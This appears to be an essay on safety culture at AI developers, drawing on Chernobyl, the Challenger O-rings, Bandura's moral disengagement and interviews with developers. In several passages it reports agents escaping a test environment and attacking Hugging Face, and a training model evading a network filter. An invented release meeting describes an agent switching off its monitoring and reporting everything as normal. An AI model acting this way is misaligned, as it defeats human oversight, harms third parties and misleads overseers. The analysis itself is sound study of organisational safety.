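# Safety culture in AI companies: how staff rationalise risky decisions and what reduces it

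## Safety culture and the decisions at stake in an AI company

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and beliefs that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals. The term began in nuclear power and has since spread to hospitals, railways and building sites. People now also use it in debates about the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because staff there must decide whether to train, test, use or release systems that may do harm. They make these decisions under deadlines and close competition, which make it easy to rationalise risky choices. Explaining, measuring and reducing this rationalisation involves both psychology and the way a company is run.

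### Where the term came from

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986. That August, Soviet officials presented their account of the disaster at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The summary report by the agency's nuclear safety advisory group, INSAG, introduced the phrase "safety culture" but did not define it. The group defined it five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance".

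INSAG divided safety culture into the framework that managers build and the way staff at every level respond to it. It expected plant operators to say they already did all this, so it added a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. It reasoned that attitudes are intangible but have effects that an observer can check.

Other definitions followed, but none has become standard. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several, including "the way we do things around here". That definition leaves out the conflict between safety and other goals, which matters because a company with no deadline to meet and no money at risk can look after safety without much of a culture. INSAG addressed the conflict by asking operators to declare that safety would override production and project schedules if necessary.

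### Safety climate and written policy

Safety climate is the priority that staff say safety has in their workplace when surveyed at one point in time. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the term in 1980 in research on Israeli manufacturing, and *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Performance in Intensive Care Units* describes that research's place in the field. Zohar argued that managers who blamed their workers for poor safety should look at the working environment instead, according to *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, a study of Indonesian construction. Staff pay attention to what the company rewards. *Safety Doesn’t Happen by Accident* explains that if the company regularly puts production ahead of safety, staff conclude that safety comes second and act accordingly.

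Safety climate is the part of safety culture that a questionnaire can measure. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, a paper on a survey for hospital staff, calls the result a snapshot that captures perceptions but mostly misses behaviour, values and competence. An AI company's survey could accurately find a reassuring climate among its engineers in March, and the company could still launch a model over its own testers' objections in April. Many authors use "climate" and "culture" interchangeably, so anyone reading a claim about "safety culture scores" should check whether the researchers used more than a questionnaire.

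Good written rules can also exist alongside a poor safety culture, and Chernobyl is the standard example. INSAG-7, the IAEA advisory group's 1992 reassessment of the accident, found that Soviet regulations seemed to include many of the requirements of a safety culture, but that the authorities had not enforced them. They had approved the basic reactor design even though it failed many of the country's own requirements.

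The written policy that matters most in AI is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer publishes which model capabilities it counts as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Under most of them, the company sets a threshold, such as a model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to protect it from theft and block its misuse, and has to stop if the protections fall short. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High", which requires safeguards before release, and "Critical", which requires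 them as early as development.

Frameworks have acquired some legal weight. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories, separately from their risk thresholds, to promote a "healthy risk culture", which suggests that its drafters did not expect written rules to produce that culture by themselves. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a model called Astra came near the critical level for cyberattack capabilities. Staff may therefore have to apply a framework while their colleagues are rewriting it.

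### Six decisions

Safety culture shows in specific decisions, most of them smaller than launching a model. The cases below are invented. The last column gives the usual pattern, though companies differ.

| Decision | What it can look like | Who usually takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or continuing a training run | A model in training gets past a network filter, and the team restarts the run before anyone knows how. | Research leads; executives for the largest runs |
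| Using a model internally | Staff get a new model with access to the company's code and chat, months before any outsider tests it. | Research and engineering managers, in some companies after a safety review |
| Cutting short a test | With two weeks of testing left and four days to launch, the team drops the tests it thinks least likely to find anything. | The head of testing, under pressure from whoever owns the launch date |
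| Releasing a model | Executives read that the safeguards are adequate apart from one gap, and approve the launch. | Senior executives, sometimes the board |
| Granting an exception to a rule | A test cluster keeps its internet connection for one more week because cutting it would ruin an experiment. | The security or safety lead who owns the rule, or the manager who wants the exception |
| Deciding whether an anomaly counts as an incident | An engineer finds that an AI agent has contacted an outside server, and files a routine bug report. | The engineer who sees it first, then a security or safety lead |

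In each case the safer choice has a certain and immediate drawback, while the harm it would prevent may never happen. For example, Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's stricter requirements slow down releases.

Companies publish more about the release decision than about any other. METR's excerpts show that at Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, give final approval. At Amazon, senior leadership decides, and at Meta, a leadership team does. Cohere's chief executive has delegated the authority to the chief scientist, and at the Korean company Naver, the board or its risk committee decides. Several of these people are presumably responsible for both the company's commercial results and its risks, so a single person can face the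 conflict between safety and other goals.

AI models can cause harm before they are released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and proposes that outside auditors examine internal use and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as the models themselves. OpenAI now describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, "may" review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the board may oversee them. This wording allows many of the decisions to be made at lower levels of the company.

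Training runs have come under formal review only recently. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI said it was still working towards a full safety case, which is a complete, evidence-based argument about the risk. Companies do sometimes choose caution at considerable expense. After a model in training exploited a configuration flaw earlier that September and gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's own account.

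Outsiders know much less about shortened tests and exceptions, because such decisions rarely leave a public record. The available evidence comes from company posts, lawsuits and occasional accounts by former employees, such as David Robinson's resignation essay.

### Near misses

The seemingly clerical choice between a bug report and an incident report determines what the rest of the company hears about. It matters most for near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. An organisation can learn much of what it would learn from an accident, without the damage, if somebody records the near miss and somebody else acts on the record.

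The Soviet nuclear industry had similar warnings, and more serious ones, before the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant discovered a design fault that meant inserting the control rods could, under some conditions, raise the reactor's power when it should have lowered it. Nobody corrected the fault or compensated for it, and INSAG thought it probably made a decisive contribution to the explosion. A reactor of the same type at Leningrad had also had an accident in 1975, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it because the organisations running the plants did not exchange such information.

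A lawsuit makes a similar charge against OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents running on the company's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs that agents were already escaping and misusing other people's computers. If that is right, the company had near misses and did not learn from them. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

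The reported number of such events depends on who counts them and how. In September OpenAI disclosed six new incidents and began introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Two months later the Attorney General's complaint stated that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and attributed the figure to the company. The two numbers may cover different periods and kinds of event, and without a shared definition of an incident, an outsider cannot tell whether they conflict.

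### Rationalisation, and risks taken for sound reasons

A rationalisation is a reason that makes a decision feel acceptable but either did not lead to it or would be rejected if people examined it as closely as they examine unwelcome reasons. Suppose a manager has already settled on a Friday launch and then hears of a gap in the safeguards. She tells herself that a less careful rival will release something similar within weeks anyway. She can rationalise in this way without lying to anyone, since she may well believe this and it may even be true. But she thought of it after making the decision, and she would have asked for evidence if someone had offered her an equally unsupported guess as a reason to delay.

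A person can take a risky decision without rationalising it. Releasing a capable model always carries some risk, but holding one back can too, for example when it would fix a weakness in the version people already use. Microsoft's framework explicitly allows a launch when the added benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An executive who weighs the two honestly and approves the launch has followed the policy, even if something later goes wrong.

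Outsiders who judge after a disaster can also be wrong about whether staff broke the rules. In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) listed several actions by the Chernobyl operators as violations, but in 1992 it acknowledged that some of them had broken no rule.

### Two diagnoses

Explanations of bad safety decisions fall broadly into two groups. In the first, a person knows, or half knows, that a decision is wrong and finds ways to ease their conscience, which the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement. In the second, the organisation has made the risky decision look normal, so the person sees little wrong with it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a process of this kind at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called it the normalisation of deviance.

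INSAG's 1986 report on Chernobyl relied on the Soviet account, which blamed the operating staff almost entirely. By 1992 the group gave much more weight to the reactor's design and the regulatory system. A Soviet commission had meanwhile asked why a whole shift, and not one reckless person, had acted as it did. It cited psychological studies that found the plant's personnel to be a typical and stable group of specialists, no better or worse than the staff of other nuclear plants. INSAG still criticised the operators, most harshly for changing the test procedure on the spot, without approval, when they knew that the plant was not in the intended condition.

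In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the organisational diagnosis to AI. They assume that people who run a hazardous system generally act in good faith on the information they have, and they look for the causes of failure in constant rush, badly set incentives and cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news. Their argument rests on past disasters in other industries, so it makes the diagnosis plausible for AI companies but doesn't measure how often it applies there. California's complaint makes a similar diagnosis in blunter terms, blaming the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety.

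Both diagnoses can be true of the same decision, but they call for different remedies. If people are quieting their consciences, the remedy has to influence the person deciding, for instance by reminding them of their own standards or having a colleague argue the other side. If the organisation has made the risky choice look normal, a conscientious person will make it without inner struggle, so the remedy has to change the schedules, the incentives and who may stop the work.

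## How people excuse a decision and how teams get used to warning signs

Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement is the best-known account of how decent people come to do harm. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) illustrated it mostly with massacres, executions and the arms trade, but he also meant it to explain everyday life in organisations. Later researchers have used it to study employees who bully a colleague or falsely call in sick.

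### How self-blame works and where it fails

Bandura assumes that most people already have moral standards. Young children behave well largely because others reward or punish them, but as they grow up they adopt standards of their own. They watch what they do and compare it with those standards, feeling satisfied if they have met them and blaming themselves if they have not. People also anticipate these feelings, so an engineer who knows she would despise herself for hiding a test result has a reason not to hide it, even if nobody would find out.

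Self-blame has to be activated, however, and Bandura identified four points at which people can prevent this. They can reinterpret the act so that it no longer looks wrong, play down their own part in it, ignore or distort its consequences, or think less of the people it harms. Their standards don't change. An engineer can sincerely believe that nobody should release an unsafe product and approve one that afternoon, because she doesn't see her approval as going against that belief. The theory therefore predicts that a person with unchanged standards may behave well in one setting and badly in another.

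### The eight mechanisms

Three of Bandura's eight mechanisms change how people see the act. *Moral justification* presents harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose. In his example, armies turn recruits into fighters by redefining killing as the defence of something they value, without changing their personalities or standards. *Euphemistic labelling* gives the conduct a milder name, as when the nuclear industry called an explosion an "energetic disassembly". *Advantageous comparison* compares the conduct with something worse. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, gives a business example: "My product kills people, but not as many as cigarettes do."

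Bandura thought these three were the most powerful group because they can replace self-blame with pride. People who believe their harmful work serves a high purpose try to become good at it. He was particularly wary of justifications that weigh present harm against a larger harm later. These rely on uncertain forecasts, and people who already favour a drastic option tend to judge the threat to be more serious. AI staff make this kind of forecast when they defend a hurried launch by predicting what a less careful rival would do.

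Two more mechanisms weaken people's sense of personal responsibility. In the first, *displacement of responsibility*, people treat a decision as someone else's, usually a superior's. Bandura's main evidence is Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what seemed to be painful electric shocks. More participants obeyed to the end when the person giving the orders was close by and had legitimate authority. Milgram's experimenter also openly took full responsibility, which managers seldom do. Bandura expected real superiors to let people know what they want but avoid asking obvious questions, so that they stay free of blame. He added that good subordinates are conscientious, but they may feel a strong duty to the boss and no responsibility for the effects of their work, so diligence does not prevent displacement.

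*Diffusion of responsibility* occurs when so many people share a decision that, as Bandura wrote, "no one really feels responsible." Companies cause this when they divide work into small tasks that each look harmless, and when they make decisions in groups. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, argues that the complexity of AI technology makes the problem worse because it is harder to tell who did what wrong. This is plausible, but he did not measure it among developers.

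The sixth mechanism is *disregard or distortion of consequences*. People avoid learning what harm they do, minimise it or, if that fails, attack the evidence. This is easier when they are far from the harm. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell as the victim's suffering became easier to see and hear. Bandura also thought the middle ranks of a hierarchy find it easiest to disengage, since they neither make the decision nor face its results. Much of this distance is built into AI work, because the people a model might harm are mostly strangers and the harm would come months later.

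The last two mechanisms concern the victims. *Dehumanisation* means seeing them as less than human, and *attribution of blame* means holding them, or the circumstances, responsible for what happens to them. In 1975 Bandura and two colleagues tested dehumanisation and diffusion of responsibility together. Participants supervised a group of problem solvers and could punish poor work with electric shocks, choosing how strong to make them. They didn't know that nobody received the shocks. Some participants set the shocks individually and others as a group, and the researchers described the problem solvers in humanising, neutral or animal-like terms. Participants chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility and when they had heard the animal-like description, and the strongest when both applied. Those who decided alone about people described in humanising terms rarely offered excuses.

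The 1975 result suggests that naming one person as the decision-maker and describing the people at risk in human terms could also make companies more cautious about releasing a model. But the participants believed they were immediately hurting a particular person, whereas an executive who approves a model accepts some probability of harm to unidentified people. The experiment did not test whether the same measures work in that situation.

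### A release meeting

Here is an invented example of how these mechanisms might sound in a meeting at an AI company. The company is a week from releasing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a customer's computers. In three of 200 test runs, the agent switched off the program recording its actions, finished its task and reported that everything had gone normally. Nobody knows why, and the people in the meeting must decide whether to postpone the launch until they do.

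| Mechanism | Remark in the meeting | Question nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "Hospitals want this for research on rare diseases. Patients pay for every week we wait." | Would two more weeks of testing delay any treatment? |
| Euphemistic labelling | "I'd file this under logging quirks." | What would we call it if a contractor had done it? |
| Advantageous comparison | "Our competitor's agent wiped a customer's database, and it's still on sale." | Does our agent meet our own standard? |
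| Displacement of responsibility | "The date came from the executive team. Our job is to hit it." | Have the executives heard about the three runs? |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "Testing, security and legal have all seen the report, and nobody objected." | Did any of them think that objecting was their job? |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | "Three runs in two hundred, and nothing broke." | How many runs will customers start on the first day? |
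| Attribution of blame | "If customers let an agent shut down programs, that's on them." | Have we told customers that it might do this? |

Six of the eight mechanisms fit easily. Attribution of blame fits only partly, because staff can blame the customers who set the permissions but not an outsider whose server the agent damages. Dehumanisation does not fit, because nobody needs to think of customers as less than human when they hardly come up. All seven remarks could come from pleasant, competent people.

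Even a true remark becomes moral disengagement when it stops someone from feeling uneasy and asking the next question. For the three runs, that question is how often the agent would switch off its own monitoring once customers are using it. If the rate in the tests holds and customers start 100,000 runs a day, this will happen about 1,500 times a day.

### When nobody sees a moral question

The people in the same meeting could approve the launch without making any of these remarks. Suppose the agenda lists the three runs as a medium-severity logging defect. The engineers discuss whether they can write a patch in five days, and the product manager works out what a delay would cost. They do this carefully and honestly, but no one mentions that somebody might get hurt.

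In 2004 Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who study ethical decisions in business, used the term "ethical fading" for what happens when people frame a choice as a business or engineering matter and lose sight of its moral side. They then judge the choice by business or engineering criteria, and may meet those criteria well. Tenbrunsel and Messick considered this self-deception and thought euphemisms were partly to blame, so their idea overlaps with Bandura's. But people who don't notice a moral question need no excuse. A manager who says that patients are waiting has at least noticed that the launch raises one, and has answered it to her own satisfaction.

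A 1999 experiment found that a small fine can change how people see a decision. Participants played managers in a polluting industry whose firms had agreed to limit their emissions. When firms risked a small fine for breaking the agreement, participants were more likely to see the choice as a business decision, and they kept to the agreement less than participants who faced no fine. The experiment was a role-play with nothing real at stake, but it suggests that if a company charges teams a token penalty for skipping a safety test, they may treat the penalty as the price of skipping it.

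Bandura wrote that once an organisation has split routine work into separate tasks, people stop thinking about the morality of what they do and attend to the details and efficiency of their own job. In an AI company, one person may write the test, another summarise the results and a third set the launch date, and it may be nobody's job to consider whether the work is morally right.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

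Ethical fading can happen in a single meeting, but the change Diane Vaughan studied at NASA took years. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were supposed to seal each joint. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan reconstructed how NASA and Thiokol had handled damage to the O-rings on earlier flights.

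The space shuttle's designers assumed that hot gas would not damage the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring. Engineers traced the damage to the putty meant to shield the ring and judged the shuttle safe to fly. When erosion reappeared in 1984, they calculated the maximum erosion the gas could cause and found in tests that a ring with deeper damage would still seal. They then treated erosion as acceptable up to a limit, rather than as something that should not happen.

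In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, engineers found soot behind the primary ring, a sign that gas had got past it. They accepted this as well, partly because they expected the backup ring to hold. On a flight that April, a primary ring in a joint near the rocket's nozzle failed to seal and the gas damaged the backup. NASA managers responded with a launch constraint, a formal block on flying until someone had dealt with the problem, and then waived it for each later flight, including Challenger's last. Each safe return seemed to confirm the previous judgement.

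The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, criticised this reasoning. Officials had noted that in one case the gas had eroded a ring only a third of the way to the point of failure, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and the damage could go further next time.

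On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for Florida, Thiokol's engineers argued in a conference call with NASA that the cold would stiffen the rings. They recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the joint on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence because gas had also leaked past a ring on a warm day, and one of them asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then returned and recommended the launch, although engineers in their office still opposed it.

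Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the safety rules and believed the risk acceptable, although she had begun her research expecting to find that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Over the years, engineers had recorded the damage, analysed it and taken it through the official reviews. NASA's rules also allowed the waivers, which look like violations to an outsider. On the evening before the launch, managers applied the agency's usual standard that engineering arguments needed numbers to support them, and the engineers knew that their numbers were weak. Vaughan called this gradual widening of what counted as acceptable, in good faith and through the proper channels, the normalisation of deviance.

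She still thought deadlines mattered. In her account, staff had become so used to pressure to fly that they treated it as part of normal engineering, and reports about the joint lost detail as they went up the hierarchy. Kroll and colleagues use Challenger to make this second point about AI. Some people in different teams at NASA and its contractors knew how the seal could fail, but the organisation never put their knowledge together. NASA also continued to accept damage after the accident, which contributed to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

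Vaughan's account is more convincing for the years before the launch than for the evening before it. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at NASA's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that the seal problem could cost lives. The remark about the two hats was a request for an engineer to look at a safety question as a manager would, which is close to a textbook case of ethical fading.

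### Is there a guilty conscience to reawaken?

Bandura, too, thought that people change step by step. He described a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned prisoners at 126 executions. The work itself did not trouble the guard, but at first he thought about it after he got home. Eventually the thoughts stopped, and it was "just another job". This outwardly resembles the history of the O-rings, since both the guard and the engineers came to accept through repetition what they would once have found disturbing.

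But the guard had an uneasy conscience, at least at first. Vaughan's engineers had no guilt to overcome in 1981, because they had examined the damage and had a technical reason for thinking it safe. If someone had reminded them of their duty to protect the crew, they could have sincerely answered that they were doing so. On her account, there may be no guilty conscience to appeal to, and such an appeal would not have changed the engineers' limit for erosion.

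To find out which account fits a decision, an investigator can look at how people handled the bad news before anyone knew the outcome. People who are quieting their consciences tend to avoid the subject. Bandura wrote of officials who deliberately stay uninformed and give their approval by hints. People who have come to see a warning sign as normal have no reason to hide it, so they write it down, pass it on and discuss it over lunch in much the same terms as in the formal review.

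Suppose the test report in the hypothetical release meeting describes all three runs and compares them with a limit of five, which the team raised from one before the previous launch. That points to normalisation. If instead a manager asked the tester to leave the runs out, or an executive asked not to receive the report, somebody probably sensed that something was wrong.

Clean records do not show that nobody made excuses. Bandura warned that people who look for written proof of wrongdoing rarely find any, because those who want deniability avoid creating it. Messages that colleagues sent one another at the time are better evidence than minutes. An investigator can also relabel the test results as a rival company's and show them to people who don't know their real source. A manager who has been making excuses for her own launch will probably judge the results more severely under the rival's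 name. A manager who has gradually come to accept more risk will approve them under either name, while an engineer from outside the team may be alarmed either way. Nobody seems to have tried this on AI developers, so it is a reasonable but unvalidated check.

### What studies of employees have found

Researchers have studied moral disengagement at work far more than normalisation, mainly because they can measure it with a questionnaire. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) pooled the results of these studies in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*. They found that employees who were more inclined to morally disengage also committed more misconduct, gave colleagues and the organisation less voluntary help, did their own jobs worse and were more likely to want to leave.

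Several personality traits predicted moral disengagement, including guilt proneness, empathy, conscientiousness and moral identity (how central being moral is to a person's self-image). Among working conditions, abusive supervision and a sense that office politics decides everything were strong predictors. Ethical leadership and fair treatment were linked to less disengagement, but relatively weakly. This suggests that dealing with a bullying manager may do more to reduce disengagement than having the chief executive give speeches about values, but these are associations, and nobody tested the effect of changing managers.

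Ogunfowora and colleagues also tested Bandura's explanation of why disengagement leads to misconduct. As he would predict, people who disengaged were less aware of moral issues, judged misconduct less severely and expected to feel less guilt about it. These differences statistically accounted for part of the link between disengagement and misconduct. The lower awareness suggests that excuses and ethical fading may often occur together. After the misconduct, however, people who disengaged more felt more guilt and shame, so their excuses had apparently weakened their consciences only temporarily. This is encouraging for interventions that try to remind people of a moral standard before a decision, provided those people are excusing the decision in the first place.

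Moral disengagement was linked to misconduct about as strongly when researchers measured it as a lasting trait as when they measured it in a single situation. Ogunfowora and colleagues also found that euphemistic labelling was more strongly linked to misconduct than moral justification or diffusion of responsibility was. They called this result preliminary because few studies had measured the mechanisms separately. If it holds up, the wording of incident reports deserves more attention than it usually gets.

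*Do ethics matter?*, a separate meta-analysis of voluntary helpfulness at work, reports a correlation of −0.34 between helpfulness and moral disengagement, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Moral disengagement would then account for about 12% of the differences in helpfulness between employees. Both figures need some caution, because the same analysis reports a correlation of 0.87 between helpfulness and ethical sensitivity, and separate traits are rarely so closely related.

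*The role of propensity to moral disengagement* (Ramos-Villagrasa, Fernández-del-Río and colleagues, 2025) found weaker relationships in a survey of 405 employees from various organisations. Propensity to moral disengagement had a correlation of −0.16 with how well people did their core tasks and −0.21 with how engaged they felt in their work. Its correlation with the ability to adapt to change was −0.09, too small to distinguish from chance. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people, which is too little to use in deciding which engineer to trust with a release.

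Most of this research concerns misconduct that harms the employer or a colleague, whereas an employee who approves a risky launch usually means to help the company. *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour* is more relevant because it covers 410 studies, with 140,808 participants, of wrongdoing that staff commit to benefit their organisation. Moral disengagement helped to explain such wrongdoing among employees who felt the organisation was putting them under stress. Among those who felt attracted to the organisation, identification with it explained the wrongdoing better. Many people join AI developers because they believe in the mission, so loyalty could lead to bad decisions there that someone looking for excuses would miss. The studies did not single out AI companies, so whether the pattern holds in them is unknown.

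### Do the excuses cause the conduct?

Excuses and misconduct would be correlated whether people find an excuse before they act, as Bandura argues, or afterwards. Suppose a survey of the people from the invented meeting, taken a month after the launch, finds that those who pushed for the launch agree more strongly that rivals do worse. That belief may have made them push, or they may have adopted it later, when the decision began to bother them. A third factor could also cause both the excuses and the misconduct. An abusive manager, for example, might drive staff to cut corners and also make them cynical about the rules.

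Repeated surveys help establish the order of events. In *Withstanding Moral Disengagement*, Paciello, Fida and colleagues (2022) analysed several rounds of questionnaires from a sample of 1,308 people in Italy. The results supported a loop in which employees who misbehaved made more excuses later, and those who made more excuses misbehaved more later. The loop was weaker among people who felt confident that they could look back critically on their own conduct and resist pressure to misbehave. Among those high in both kinds of confidence, earlier misconduct did not lead to further misconduct through excuses. Repeated surveys still cannot rule out a hidden cause that persists from one round to the next, such as an abusive manager.

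An experiment could show more firmly whether misconduct leads people to make excuses, but a well-known attempt has not held up. *Dishonest deed, clear conscience* (Shu, Gino and Bazerman, 2011) reported four studies in which people's own dishonesty increased their moral disengagement, and later researchers, including Paciello and her colleagues, cited it as evidence of this. In a May 2025 statement on a web page about the origin of the paper's data (Many Co-Authors, *Dishonest Deed, Clear Conscience*), Max Bazerman said he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He had cooperated in a repeat of the second study, which failed to confirm the original result. He also reported that he had never had access to the raw data from any of the four studies.

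Whether excuses come before or after a risky decision affects what challenging them can achieve. A colleague who challenges them in the release meeting may change the outcome if the excuses come first. If they mostly come afterwards, the challenge will be too late for that launch, but it may still keep the team from treating the decision as a precedent. The loop that Paciello and colleagues describe would allow both effects, which is a reason to question excuses before a launch and again when the team reviews it.

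## What is known about staff at AI developers

Researchers have interviewed well over a hundred AI developers about the ethics of their work, but apparently few who build the most capable models. Outsiders know about staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly from people who resigned, a staff letter and a lawsuit. The interviewers chose their participants and questions more carefully, but the people who resigned had been much closer to decisions about powerful models.

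### Excuses in health-care AI

The most detailed study of developers' excuses comes from American health care. For *Not in my AI*, Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022) interviewed people who worked on machine learning that makes predictions about patients or insurance claims. They picked 15 organisations of different types and sizes and contacted 76 people between July 2019 and July 2020, of whom 40 agreed to an hour-long interview. Most of the 40 worked at health-care software companies, and 16 were senior managers.

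The interviewers asked about the benefits and harms of the products and about regulation. They did not ask directly who was responsible for preventing harm, but many participants brought it up. About 70% of the 40 participants made a statement that showed moral engagement, but most of these statements showed only that the speaker had noticed a moral issue. Fewer participants accepted any responsibility for it, and few described doing anything about it. One of those few had steered colleagues away from building models that predicted costs.

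Other participants played down the harm or their own part in it. Nichol and colleagues sorted these remarks into eight kinds.

| What the remark plays down | Kind of remark | What one developer argued |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | No difference | Stolen financial data can ruin a life more thoroughly than leaked health data. |
| The risk | The status quo is worse | A person deciding on gut feeling is scarier than a computer. |
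| The risk | Benefits justify the risks | Machine learning has hurt minorities, but it has a lot to offer medicine. |
| The risk | Not in my AI | Bias may be a problem in medical devices, but there is little risk in software that supports clinicians' decisions. |
| Responsibility | The software doesn't decide | It only tells the clinician where to look. |
| Responsibility | Off-label use | The effects depend on what users intend, and the makers intend good. |
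| Responsibility | Not my job | I'm not a health economist, so I haven't tried to optimise for that. |
| Responsibility | Regulation prevents harm | Federal law already forbids it, so we were comfortable going ahead. |

Several of these arguments may be correct. In many hospitals, for instance, clinicians do make the final decision, and citing this becomes an excuse only if the developer has reason to think that busy clinicians will accept whatever the software suggests. Nichol and colleagues had no record of what their participants did at work, so they could not check. They noted that the arguments resemble Bandura's moral disengagement but did not claim that participants were morally disengaging.

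Hardly any participants made both engaged and disengaged statements, but one who did suggests that developers don't divide neatly into two types. The participant who relied on federal law also said they would probably work elsewhere if they didn't expect the products to benefit patients. They and some colleagues had raised a concern with the company, discussed it and concluded that the law would take care of it. A conscientious employee had raised the right question, and the group settled it with an argument that may or may not have been good enough.

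Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020) described another excuse in *This is Just a Prototype*. The developers they interviewed felt responsible mostly for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They had ethical concerns too, but thought them irrelevant during development, and some said that nobody needed to take responsibility for a prototype. That assumption is fairly safe for an app that nobody has installed, but it could be more dangerous at a company that trains large models, because an AI agent can attack someone else's computers while its developers are still testing it.

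### Do developers think they can stop a project?

Tricia Griffin and two colleagues studied a broader group in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* (2024). Griffin interviewed 40 developers from around the world between February and October 2022, for about 45 minutes each. Seven worked in technology, seven in health care, seven at universities and the rest in nine other industries. She promised them anonymity, and they agreed not to discuss particular companies or projects. These terms made it safer for them to talk, but they also mean that nobody can check the accounts against what happened.

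Most participants knew about the ethical debates in their field, and 32 could describe at least one issue in some detail. In the previous five years, 27 had been unsure of the ethical thing to do while working with a dataset or model. When Griffin asked where they had gone for help, or would go, 15 named trusted colleagues and 11 named their managers. Nine said there was nowhere to go, and nobody mentioned an ethics code. A company that wants to influence these decisions would probably achieve more by preparing the colleagues people already consult than by rewriting its ethics code.

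Griffin also asked whether developers could pause a project, or withdraw part of a product, while somebody investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only raise the matter with a manager, and seven said they had no such authority. Seven participants knew of projects that developers had halted for ethical reasons. Participants generally felt they had much less power to intervene once a system was in use.

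These numbers are encouraging, but they reflect what people believe they could do, and some of the 17 may never have tried. Authority to stop a project also doesn't help if people don't notice a reason to use it, and Griffin found that developers often made ethical choices while thinking of them as technical ones. One participant described having one metric for safety and another for fairness, and settling on a balance between them. Someone who thinks of this as tuning a system is unlikely to halt the project over it. Almost half of the participants considered their occupation neither ethical nor unethical, and several called algorithms "just tools" and held the people who used them responsible for any harm.

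Griffin and her colleagues later wrote about developers' excuses in *Excuses, excuses* (2025), which relies on philosophy and existing studies rather than new interviews. They reject the "problem of many hands" (the difficulty of holding anyone to account for something that many people helped to make) as a general excuse for developers, and cite evidence that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role. They argue that developers lack a professional community that would examine their choices, and often lack a workplace where they can act on their own moral judgement.

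In *AI's moral architects*, a Maastricht University interview about her doctoral research, Griffin said more bluntly that contributing only a small piece of a system gives developers plausible deniability and makes it easier to go along. Those who object can resign, or become whistleblowers and probably give up their careers. They can also do the job badly on purpose or claim that an unethical request isn't technically feasible. So when staff keep telling a manager that something is impossible, they may have a moral objection they don't dare to raise openly.

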